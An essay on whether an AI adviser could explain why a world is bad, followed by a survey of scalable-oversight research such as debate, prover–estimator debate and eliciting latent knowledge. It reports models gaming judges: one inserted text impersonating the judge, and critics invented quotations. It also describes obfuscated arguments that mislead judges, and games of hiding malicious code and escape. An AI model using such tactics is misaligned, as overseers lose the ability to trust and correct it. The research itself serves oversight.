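Adhikari's team knew why thermal noise was bad as soon as they found it. People judging a plan for a whole society might see a fault without recognising it as one. Even if they couldn't specify a good outcome, they could ask an honest adviser, far more capable than any human, to explain the plan's faults. That would fail if an outcome could be terrible by our values in a way that no adviser could explain.

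Stuart Armstrong, who introduced siren worlds, considers this possibility in *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* (2019). He uses *hellworld* to mean a world of very low value by our standards, such as one in which large numbers of simulated people are tortured. He argues that a hellworld could be too complicated to describe to us, but that a trustworthy adviser could still summarise what was wrong with it.

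### Too complicated to describe

The first half of the argument has four premises:

1. Anyone describing things to us can describe only finitely many.
2. They can describe far fewer without fundamentally changing our values.
3. A powerful AI that wanted to build a hellworld could make its terrible parts too complicated to describe.
4. We have no reason to think that the worlds beyond description are all good.

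The first premise is true. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day over 80 years would get through about seven billion words, less than one for each person now alive. But a judge can reject a world without hearing about all of it. "The tap water contains lead" is enough to reject a plan for a city, and it could be true of any number of different cities. A commenter on Armstrong's post compared this to a mathematical proof, which summarises one aspect of a formal system. An adviser might similarly pick out the few facts that show a world to be terrible.

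The third premise is harder to assess, because making a harm indescribable is more difficult than hiding it. Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, suggested that people with a reasonable definition of suffering could fairly easily detect whether a world's inhabitants were suffering. Armstrong replied that this would be hard or impossible if a superintelligence had deliberately hidden the suffering. That is a serious problem for inspectors working alone, but an adviser that knew where the suffering was could tell them.

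A fault might be harder to describe if nobody suffered from it. Sotala's example was Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where people are happy in a superficial way and have lost their individuality. The inhabitants don't mind, so we have to appeal to our own values to explain what is wrong. Sotala doubted that this was a hellworld, because such lives still seem better than nothing. Perhaps the faults that are hardest to explain are also among the less terrible ones. But Huxley explained the faults of his world in a novel, so the example is poor evidence about faults that nobody could explain.

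The fourth premise is reasonable if a world can be bad even if nobody could ever explain why. In the second half of his argument, Armstrong questions whether this is possible.

### What an adviser could still report

Armstrong now supposes that people have a powerful AI adviser with whatever good aims they need it to have. It always speaks in a way that increases their understanding. The adviser could trivially summarise any indescribable hellworld by telling people that it is one. Armstrong thinks it could do better:

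1. A hellworld is a world that goes against our values.
2. Our values are vague and changeable, so working out what they are takes some procedure. It might look for the values that stay constant, reconcile the ones that conflict, or extrapolate what we would want if we knew more.
3. The adviser can follow this procedure and apply the result to the world in question.
4. It can therefore tell us roughly which value the world violates and which part of the procedure produced that value.

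He adds that our values come from us. If nobody could tell us, even approximately, which of our values a world violated, it is hard to see how it could violate them.

A moral realist, who thinks that things are good or bad independently of what anyone values, would reject the first premise. For a realist, a world could be terrible even if it came out as good under every procedure for working out human values. We can rely on the premise here only because the question is whether a world could be terrible *by our values*.

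The second premise allows procedures whose results would be very hard to explain. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. He used the word *distance* for the difficulty of explaining such an extrapolated wish to the person it came from. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond that is actually in box B, the distance is short, because he will change his mind when told. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument first. At long distance, he would find his own extrapolated wish "blankly incomprehensible".

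An adviser could name a long-distance value and the step that produced it, and Fred would still have no idea why it mattered. A value that derives from us may still be inexplicable to us. The trillionth digit of π follows from a definition that schoolchildren learn, but nobody can explain why it is that digit except by doing the calculation. A value might follow from our present values through a calculation just as long.

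Armstrong's argument therefore supports a weak kind of summary, and it is unclear how much this would help a judge. A judge who trusts the adviser completely can reject the world once told it is a hellworld, without knowing which value it violates, but if the judge has doubts, they cannot check a claim about a value they don't understand. The summary helps most when the judge can follow part of it, for instance by recognising that the early steps fairly represent their current beliefs.

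The third premise depends on there being a single procedure to follow. If there isn't one, Armstrong suggests that the adviser could list the plausible ways of formalising our values and report which of them class the world as a hellworld. If nearly all of them do, the judge has a good reason to reject that world. If they are evenly split, the judge can only choose between them by relying on the values they were supposed to clarify.

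### Pain, arithmetic and bad art

One commenter tried to think of an indescribable hellworld. In it, animals and people who cannot speak feel a pain infinitely worse than anything ever felt on Earth, but cannot report it. Everything else looks normal, so we might be living there now. Armstrong agreed, but pointed out that the commenter had "just described it to us". The commenter saw that no example could work, because giving one means describing it. People who argue for inexpressible facts cannot give examples either, for the same reason. The lack of examples is therefore not evidence against indescribable hellworlds.

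The commenter next appealed to Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic and simple enough for a computer to list leaves some true statements unprovable. If explaining is a kind of proving, some true statements about how bad a world is may have no explanation. Armstrong answered that he feared this and was trying to see whether the idea made sense.

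The analogy with Gödel's theorem is loose, because his unprovable statements can at least be written down, and people seldom explain why something is bad by deriving it from fixed axioms. Results of this kind more clearly limit what an adviser can know than what it can explain. Suppose a world contains a machine that will begin torturing everyone if a certain program ever halts. Since no general method can settle whether programs halt, even a superhuman adviser might not know whether that world is terrible. It could still explain the danger and admit that it did not know.

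The commenter's last example was art that they could tell was bad without being able to explain why in formal language. Armstrong did not answer this, but the example seems less worrying than the others. The commenter recognises a bad painting by looking at it, so an adviser could show people the bad part of a world instead of explaining it. This would not work if the fault lay in how the whole world fitted together, because nobody can see a whole civilisation at once.

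### Ten years of lectures

A reader asked Armstrong for evidence that far fewer things can be described to us without fundamentally changing our values. Armstrong replied by asking whether the reader could imagine sitting through a ten-year lecture without their values changing somewhat in response to the content.

Sotala thought a lecture would mainly change people's *instrumental* values, the things they want for the sake of something else, and leave alone their *terminal* values, the things they want for their own sake. Someone who learns that a charity wastes its money stops wanting to donate to it, but still wants to help the poor. Armstrong replied that in many areas people have no terminal values until somebody presents them with a problem. They then form some, often depending on how the problem was phrased, and stick to them. He gave the example of Soviet and American journalists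 visiting each other's countries. In a survey experiment, Americans were more willing to admit Soviet reporters if the interviewer had first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American ones.

If Armstrong is right, two honest advisers could describe the same world in different orders and leave the same judge with opposite opinions of it, neither of them mistaken about the facts. *How to solve deception and still fail* (2023), an essay on how plans that people honestly approve of can still be bad, suggests a way to think about such changes in a passage on AI systems that modify themselves. It compares changing one's values to water flowing downhill, and warns against plans that end in the ocean, because so many rivers reach the ocean that arriving there preserves almost nothing about where the water started. By this standard, people should distrust a lecture that would bring almost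 any listener to the same view, whatever their prior values. The standard isn't conclusive, since a good argument can also persuade people with very different values.

The journalists example also suggests that values are partly undefined until somebody has to apply them. People's moral intuitions developed for dealing with relatives, neighbours and rivals, and may not settle whether a trillion barely contented minds would be better than a billion very happy ones. Concepts can also be undefined for some cases. The word "alive" clearly applies to a dog and not to a stone, but it is less clear whether it applies to a virus. It may be just as unclear whether "contented" applies to a mind very unlike ours.

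There may be no fact about whether some worlds are terrible by our values. An adviser would fail to explain what was wrong with such a world because there would be nothing definite to explain. Extrapolating our values might not help, because equally reasonable extrapolations could give different answers. An honest adviser would say that our values do not yet decide the case. People would then have a reason to keep their options open, and little reason to let an optimiser decide for them by choosing how to phrase the question.

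*How to solve deception and still fail* goes further, claiming that if it is "sufficiently non-obvious that something is wrong, then it's not wrong at all". This would be false as a claim about facts, because the damage from chlorofluorocarbons was not obvious to anyone for decades. It is much more plausible as a claim about values once the facts are known. After chemists had explained that a thinner ozone layer would lead to more skin cancer, nobody needed persuading that this was bad.

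### Worlds that only look bad

Armstrong's reasoning also applies in reverse. If goodness depends on our values, then a good world is good for reasons we could eventually appreciate. So if a world looks strange and bad at first, and still looks bad after years of study with tools whose reasoning people can follow, it is more likely that someone made a mistake in designing it than that it is the best possible world.

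One objection is that this treats present-day ethics as finished. If the Romans had vetoed every future that offended them, they might have kept slavery permanently. But the Romans could understand the case against slavery. Around 380 Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in the Roman Empire, preached that nobody had the right to own a human being. Most slaveholders were unmoved, and most Romans would have rejected a world without slavery, but an adviser could have explained to them what was good about it. The objection is a good reason not to let current opinion decide the future, but it does not show that a world could be good for reasons nobody can grasp.

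A second objection is that small differences between people can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose a minor genetic difference determined whether people, after full reflection, believed that the characters they imagine have moral worth. Those who believed it would want to alter human brains so that nobody could create and discard such characters, and the others would find the alteration monstrous. Each group's ideal world would horrify the other, and both could explain why, so the case is a problem for anyone who speaks of "our" values as if people shared one set.

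Yudkowsky would give an unexplained "don't" much more weight than an unexplained "do". He imagines that our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for no reason we can comprehend. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. A judge who followed Yudkowsky's rule would reject a world because of a warning they could not understand, but would not accept one because of a recommendation they could not understand.

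The rule makes sense when rejecting a plan leaves people free to look for another. It is riskier when delay is dangerous. It also gives the adviser a lot of power, because if people have ten plans and obey every unexplained warning, the adviser can choose the plan for them by warning against the other nine.

### Finding an adviser to trust

Armstrong concludes that people could avoid hellworlds, and presumably aim for very good worlds, if they had a trustworthy and *corrigible* AI (one that lets people correct it) to debate proposals or act as devil's advocate. In reply to a commenter, he agreed that, given a definition of corrigibility, a trustworthy adviser could also describe how a plan would take away people's ability to correct an AI. Whether a plan would do that may be easier for people to judge than whether a whole world is good, because it depends on fewer of their values.

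*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020) uses the name "No Indescribable Hellworlds" for the hypothesis that every bad plan has an explanation that would lead people to reject it, and describes it as neither clearly true nor clearly false. The essay also shows that the hypothesis would not be enough, because an AI trained to argue against plans may learn to produce clever objections to good ones too. People also need every bad argument to have an explanation of why it is bad, so that somebody can expose a false objection, then any false reply to that, and so on. Even this may not protect them if the false replies are as convincing as the true ones.

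It would not be enough for the adviser to avoid lying, either. According to *How to solve deception and still fail*, true statements in the right order can convince people of too many things. If developers select an AI for winning approval, it may make an honest and persuasive case for something like King Midas's wish, which he approved of until he tried to eat. Armstrong's adviser must meet a higher standard, under which everything it tells people has to improve their understanding.

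A commenter on the same post argued that no AI could avoid misleading people altogether, since any statement makes some of a listener's expectations more accurate and others less so. An adviser can only try to avoid misleading people in ways that matter to them, so it has to know what they value. Another commenter was more hopeful and expected the owners of an honest superintelligence to begin by asking which questions they would regret asking. But to answer that well, the AI would already need a good understanding of their values. Armstrong was "very sceptical" that people would obtain a corrigible or trustworthy AI, and thought that if they did, they would probably have solved the whole problem of building an AI that is good for humanity.

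## Giving the human judge help from other AI systems

Even if nobody can build an adviser as trustworthy as the one Armstrong imagines, people might get useful help from AI systems they don't trust. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that aim to let judges supervise systems more capable than themselves. The best known is debate, in which two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers and try to expose each other's mistakes. The person judges only the point that decides the argument, which can be much smaller than the original question.

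### A debate about prime numbers

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method. One of its examples is a dispute about how many primes lie below some limit. Suppose the limit is 1,000 and two AI systems, Alice and Bob, are debating. The true answer is 168, but Alice says 169. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to test every number below 1,000.

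1. Alice has to say how many of her primes are below 500. She says 95, which is correct, and this commits her to 74 between 500 and 999.
2. A false total must be false in at least one half. Bob says that the upper half is wrong.
3. Alice splits that range at 750 and claims 37 primes on each side. The true counts are 37 and 36, so Bob disputes the upper side.
4. They continue halving. After at most ten rounds only one number remains, say 871, which Alice has to claim is prime.
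5. The judge finds that 871 is 13 × 67, and Bob wins.

If Alice had said 168 and given true counts throughout, Bob would have lost whichever range he disputed, so her best strategy is to tell the truth from the start. The judge's work grows very slowly with the size of the question. To settle a dispute over the number of primes below 10¹⁰⁰, the judge would need about 333 rounds of simple arithmetic and would still test only one number.

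Arguments about practical matters can narrow in the same way. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine one AI writing a large change to a program and another reviewing it. The reviewer claims that a function gives the wrong value for a particular input. The first AI traces the function step by step, the reviewer disputes one call to a software library, and the disagreement comes down to which version of the library is installed, which a person can look up without having read the program.

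The judge should not stop the debate as soon as they feel sure. In another of Irving and colleagues' examples, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds obviously better until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after any of these statements might have chosen wrongly. The debate ends when one side thinks nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind.

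### What perfect debaters could establish

To work out how far debate extends a judge's reach, Irving and colleagues replace the person with a fast algorithm, H, that answers yes or no. With no help, H can settle questions in P. If one AI may offer evidence x, the judge can settle any question of the form "is there an x that H accepts?", which gives NP. An opponent adds a second step:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

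which means that there is an answer x to question q that H accepts whatever objection y the opponent raises. If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP. It also contains problems such as deciding who would win a game of Go, with a limit on the number of turns, if both sides played perfectly.

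Debate is attractive for judging plans because an opponent can respond. A claim that no chain of events would turn a plan into a disaster seldom has a short proof. In a debate, Alice can make the claim without proving it, and Bob has to name a chain of events that she cannot rebut. The interactive proofs described earlier cover the same class of problems with a single prover, but someone must first turn the claim into algebra.

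The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge always gets the last point right. Perfect play can require unlimited computing power. In the debate about primes, Bob has to know the true count for every range that Alice mentions. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would need about 10⁵⁰ steps for primes of up to 100 digits, which neither debater could carry out, although the judge could still do the judging. They describe the theorem as an analogy and base their hopes on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

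In the first experiment in "AI safety via debate", two AI agents took turns revealing pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit to a simple classifier. When the classifier saw only six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. The agents could choose which pixels to reveal but could not forge them. Someone judging a plan has fewer facts that debaters cannot forge, because much of the evidence consists of predictions, which nobody can check in advance.

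### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report tests in which people debated physics questions before human judges. They found several dishonest tactics and ways to block most of them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning suited the argument. To prevent this with AI debaters, they propose saving a copy of the debater when it makes the statement, so that the opponent can question a copy that doesn't know how the debate continued.

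They found no remedy for what they call *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can locate the flaw. Suppose x is the product of two secret primes, each 1,000 digits long. A quick standard test shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows a feasible way to find its factors. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which one. If he picks a range without a factor, the debate continues on a claim that is true, and he loses.

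A judge could probably see through this particular trick, because Bob can explain the quick test. Barnes and Christiano found that debaters could do much the same in physics, where it was harder to spot. A debater defending an answer chooses a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater asserts the claim, builds on it, and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, about five of ten such claims will be false, which is plenty to support a false conclusion. The debater doesn't know which ones are false, so cross-examination won't reveal them.

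The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because honest ones can be as long as dishonest ones. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, less than half of the tree already had about 30 steps, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single step to favour the honest side. Whether a complicated argument is honest or dishonest, the judge hears one debater say that a flaw is very unlikely and the other say that there must be one somewhere, and spot checks nearly always find nothing wrong.

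This removes most of the benefit expected from the theorem. If the debaters have only polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano think the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. These are roughly the claims with a written proof that a fast checker can verify using some random choices. Debate would then have little advantage over asking for a proof, though it could still save the judge a lot of reading. But experts are often justifiably 90 per cent confident of things they could not prove to a layperson step by step in any reasonable time, and many important decisions depend on that kind of confidence.

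### Making the debaters bet

In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered one answer, *doubly efficient debate*. It drops the repeated narrowing and requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater can then always win with a feasible amount of computing. In the programming example, the author would have to document why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. But according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an argument written in steps a person could judge may be far too long for the AI to write, even when the AI can reach the conclusion in a short computation.

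In *Prover–estimator debate*, Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, now gives the probability that each is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice earns points if she can say whether one of his probabilities is too high or too low. She then picks a claim to divide further, and the debate ends with a question for the human judge.

Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of them is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 points when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false:

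0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

She also gains nothing on average by saying that the estimate is too high. Bob can therefore defeat an obfuscated argument without finding the flaw, as long as he estimates roughly correctly how likely each claim is to contain it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates good enough to keep a dishonest Alice's average winnings near zero. He must be able to draw on Alice's own abilities, as he could if both were copies of one model, and he needs somewhat more computing power than she does. The bound on his effort contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims Alice splits each claim into. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so each claim has to be split into only a few.

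An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if she also knows whether each smaller claim that comes up is true, and if her argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if, when each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works. A sixth of all the studies could turn out to be worthless without changing the majority result, and ρ is 4. An argument that fails if any one of its 100 steps fails has a ρ of 100. If each step were wrong 1 per cent of the time and no two errors ever coincided, the conclusion could be wrong every time.

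If Alice's argument is unstable, Bob can assign slightly low probabilities to many of her claims and defeat her even though she is right. The procedure therefore fails in the safer direction, by rejecting true claims. This could be a serious drawback when judging plans, because a claim that nothing will go disastrously wrong often depends on many separate things all going right.

Honesty's guaranteed advantage can also be tiny. An honest Alice is guaranteed an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points, where d is the number of times the debate divides a claim. If ρ is 4 and the debate divides a claim ten times, that is about one four-millionth of a point, which developers would struggle to detect in training. The first version of the paper also defined stability in a way that left an error in the theorem's main proof. The corrected version is dated July 2026, 13 months after the first.

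### Dividing the work and questioning the planner

People can also divide a task without staging an argument. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes *factored cognition*, in which a person breaks a difficult task into parts that each take a manageable time. Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) how developers could use this to train models. They first train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then does a bigger task by handing parts of it to the model, and the developers train a second model to imitate the whole team. If they repeat this and each round multiplies the number of small tasks by ten, the seventh model will imitate work made up of a million small tasks.

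Small errors add up in such a tree. If a result depends on 1,000 answers and each is right 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the rest, all of them will be right only 37 per cent of the time. Obfuscated arguments are also a problem, because whoever divides the task can do it in a way that hides a mistake. Some skills are also hard to break into small questions. A grandmaster may know that a sacrifice is sound from having seen thousands of positions, and a beginner could not reach the same judgement by answering a list of simple questions.

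A more direct approach is to get the planner to report what it already knows, which researchers call *eliciting latent knowledge*. As Barnes and Christiano describe the aim, a model that recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences should also report those consequences to people. The optimiser in the water-supply example might choose its pipe lining because it predicts that the lining will fail only after the engineers' forecast ends. If the engineers could make the optimiser report this prediction, they would not have to discover the problem themselves.

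It is hard to reward the right answers. Suppose the engineers check the reports they can and reward the true ones. A model that reports what it believes will do well, but so will a model that reports what the engineers would believe after investigating. The two models give different answers about the lining, but they give the same answers to every question the engineers can check, so training on more of those questions doesn't separate them.

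Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning from knowledge that comes from recognising patterns in large amounts of data. Debate can at best bring out the reasoning. They suggest that people may have to assess the pattern-based knowledge by studying how models apply it to new cases and deciding when to trust it. Even if both methods worked completely, they would reveal only what the optimiser knows. If an optimiser had proposed chlorofluorocarbons in 1930 without foreseeing the damage to the ozone layer, neither method would have revealed that danger to the judge.

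### Human judges and AI judges

Early experiments on debate gave mixed results. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that it helped judges who could not see the text a question was about, because the debaters could quote the relevant passages. The same year, a team at Google DeepMind found little or no consistent benefit for judges who were not missing such information.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about scientific and technological subjects that few of them would know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between a true and a false statement and later answered again. About half began with a mistaken general belief about the subject. In the main condition, participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each arguing for one statement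 in three turns of up to 100 words. Others questioned a single AI adviser, which might argue for either statement.

| What judges did | Right before | Right after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Questioned one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, then voted in groups, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

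The 507 people were split across five conditions, so the main result comes from far fewer, apparently 92 judging by its percentages. Of these, 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. That is a real improvement, but it started from a score below chance, and if all 92 had guessed at random, at least 53 would have been right about 9 per cent of the time. The paper suggests that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the evidence is weak, since the score on those questions, 58.4 per cent, was not significantly better than guessing. Confidence was more informative, as among judges who had read a debate, including those who later discussed it in groups, those who were at least 75 per cent confident were right 74 per cent of the time.

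The results for AI judges are more varied than the paper's title implies. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0, a drop just short of statistical significance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. Most of these models probably knew the relevant facts already, so they had less to gain than the human judges did.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a more specific explanation of when debate helps. AI judges assessed proposed solutions to 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, with or without an AI critic that was free to agree with the solution. In three of five pairings of judge and critic, the critic reduced the judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling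 right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge and made no difference.

One critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so shorter debates could save money. But the critics had no reason to mislead, and a judge mostly needs to hear an honest critic's objection only once. Rebuttals should matter more when either side may be lying.

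### Rewarding models for winning debates

In most of these studies, researchers asked already trained models to argue. But debate was meant as a way to train models, and training is a much harder test of the judge because the models learn what persuades it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate training at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions of a stronger one. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

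When the solver argued alone, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy improved at first and then fell. It had learned to insert passages impersonating the judge. By the time training was 30 per cent complete, 90 per cent of its solutions contained such passages. The judge's own comments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The researchers then trained the same model to criticise solutions as well as write them, and rewarded the critic for every vote that the solver lost. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, against 72.6 without the critic and 77.3 for a solver trained on the correct answers. The gain of two percentage points is modest, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

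These results depended on limiting each critique to 50 to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic soon won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge tended to believe longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The limit's drawback is that some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain.

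Another of their experiments counts against the idea that lies are easier to refute than to tell. They used the correct answers to train a critic. When rewarded for recognising wrong solutions, it learned to do so accurately, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that was on. When they weakened the judge by forbidding it to reason at length, the critic began inventing quotations, which the judge often believed. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's verdicts, though both sides used capital letters and accusations.

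### Advisers who try to agree

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, think that rewarding persuasion is the mistake. In their procedure, two advisers look for the *crux* of their disagreement, the premise or step on which it depends. After each exchange, each adviser may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker AI judge then gives a verdict.

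They tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the advisers had initially answered correctly. On average the judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time, compared with 49.2 per cent after a debate between advisers who had to defend their first answers. On these questions, judges also did better after reading independent arguments from both advisers (57.0 per cent) than after a debate.

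The judges contributed very little to this result. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96 per cent of cases, and the judge then adopted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Always believing the stronger adviser would have given the right answer 64.6 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the judges did. The procedure improves the advice but not the judge's ability to evaluate it. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are basically honest, but two dishonest advisers could agree on a false answer just as easily. With a more capable judge, debate did slightly better than collaboration.

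### Judgement calls and shared mistakes

Every version of debate assumes that a person can settle the last point. That is easy if the point is whether 871 is prime, but *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, considers a case in which it may stay hard. In this case, AI systems do most of the research on whether the next AI system is safe, and people have to judge the resulting assessment. Breaking the assessment into smaller questions might leave them to decide how much an experiment on a small model, deliberately made to misbehave, reveals about a large one. Experts disagree about such questions, and dividing them further may only produce more of them.

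*Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks* are tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For much of the nineteenth century, physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible ether, and they gave up the idea only after experiments and a better theory. Science recovers from such mistakes because people can keep testing, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

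The paper's other objection is that combining the answers can create false confidence if their errors are correlated. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a system is safe, and each would have a 30 per cent chance of reaching that conclusion even if the system were dangerous. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong about a dangerous system is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that they all rely on the same false assumption, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5 per cent. An assessment that assumed independence would then understate that chance by a factor of thousands, even though each study may be sound by its own standards. AI systems that share training data and methods are especially likely to make the same mistakes, and the people reviewing them also share biases.

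Carro and colleagues' panels of AI judges show this on a small scale. In panels made up of one model, outnumbered judges switched to the majority's answer 25.8 per cent of the time when they were right and 17.7 per cent of the time when they were wrong. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not help. Discussion did raise the scores of seven-judge panels that mixed several models, from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, but the researchers had also given those judges different personalities, so the mixture of models may not have been the cause.

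Prover–estimator debate deals with part of the problem, because Bob can say how the truth of one claim depends on another. But he can do this only for the few claims in each round, and the theorem treats the human's final answers as correct by definition. If people are consistently wrong about some kind of question, both debaters will learn to give the answer that people expect.

Bowkis and colleagues don't reject dividing up tasks, which helps whenever the smaller questions are easier to judge than the original one, even if they are still matters of opinion. It is unknown how often this is true of AI safety research. It may be true less often of a plan for a whole society, where the smaller questions include how to weigh one group's interests against another's.

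### How large a gap anyone has tested

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight holds up as the gap in ability widens. They had language models of varying strength play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or see through a "Houdini". In one, Houdini hides malicious behaviour in a program and the Guard inspects the code. In another, Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company. They rated the models on the Elo scale that chess players use, where the weaker player's chance of winning is

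1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)).

A gap of 400 points gives the weaker player one chance in 11. The researchers estimated how often oversight would succeed against a Houdini whose general ability was 400 points above the Guard's:

| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a secret traitor | 13.5% |
| Hidden malicious code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

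Success rates were lower still against stronger systems. Debate had by far the highest rate, but a judge guessing at random in a single two-sided debate would be right half the time. The games also measure abilities other than deception. Stronger models did better at hiding malicious code mainly because their code worked more often, and the Guards caught working examples from stronger and weaker models about equally often.

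These estimates already allow for the common proposal to cross a large gap in stages, where people check a slightly stronger system, use it to check a stronger one, and so on. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the chances for each stage multiplied together. Five stages with a 90 per cent chance each give an overall chance of only 59 per cent, and ten stages would each need 99.9 per cent to reach 99 per cent overall. Regulators set much stricter safety standards for other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues note that American nuclear reactors must have less than a one-in-10,000 chance of core damage per year.

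Nobody knows how many Elo points would separate people from a superhuman planner. The best chess programs are rated roughly 800 points above the best human players, though the ratings come from different pools of opponents. Under the Elo formula, the weaker side would have about a 1 per cent chance of winning with a gap that large.

Most of the ability gaps in the other experiments were small. Kenton and colleagues' judge could solve two thirds of the mathematics problems itself, while the solver it supervised never solved much more than three quarters. Their judge and solver were also similar models with similar training, and they warn that people overseeing a superhuman system might fail in different ways. But they also point out that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next, which would make a small gap realistic. Elasky and colleagues tested a wider gap, with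 a judge that could solve 12.5 per cent of the logic puzzles and a debater that could solve 62.5 per cent, and the critic still helped. However, solutions to those puzzles are either right or wrong, and a judge can check them without any outside information.

Carro and colleagues' human judges were laypeople deciding questions that specialists could have answered. Bowkis and colleagues propose more tests of this kind on harder material, using tasks that only experts can judge, or research problems that people have already solved but the AI has not seen. Researchers could then measure how close assisted non-experts come to the experts' verdicts. This method would not work for a plan that experts can't judge either, because nobody would have a reliable verdict to compare with the judge's.
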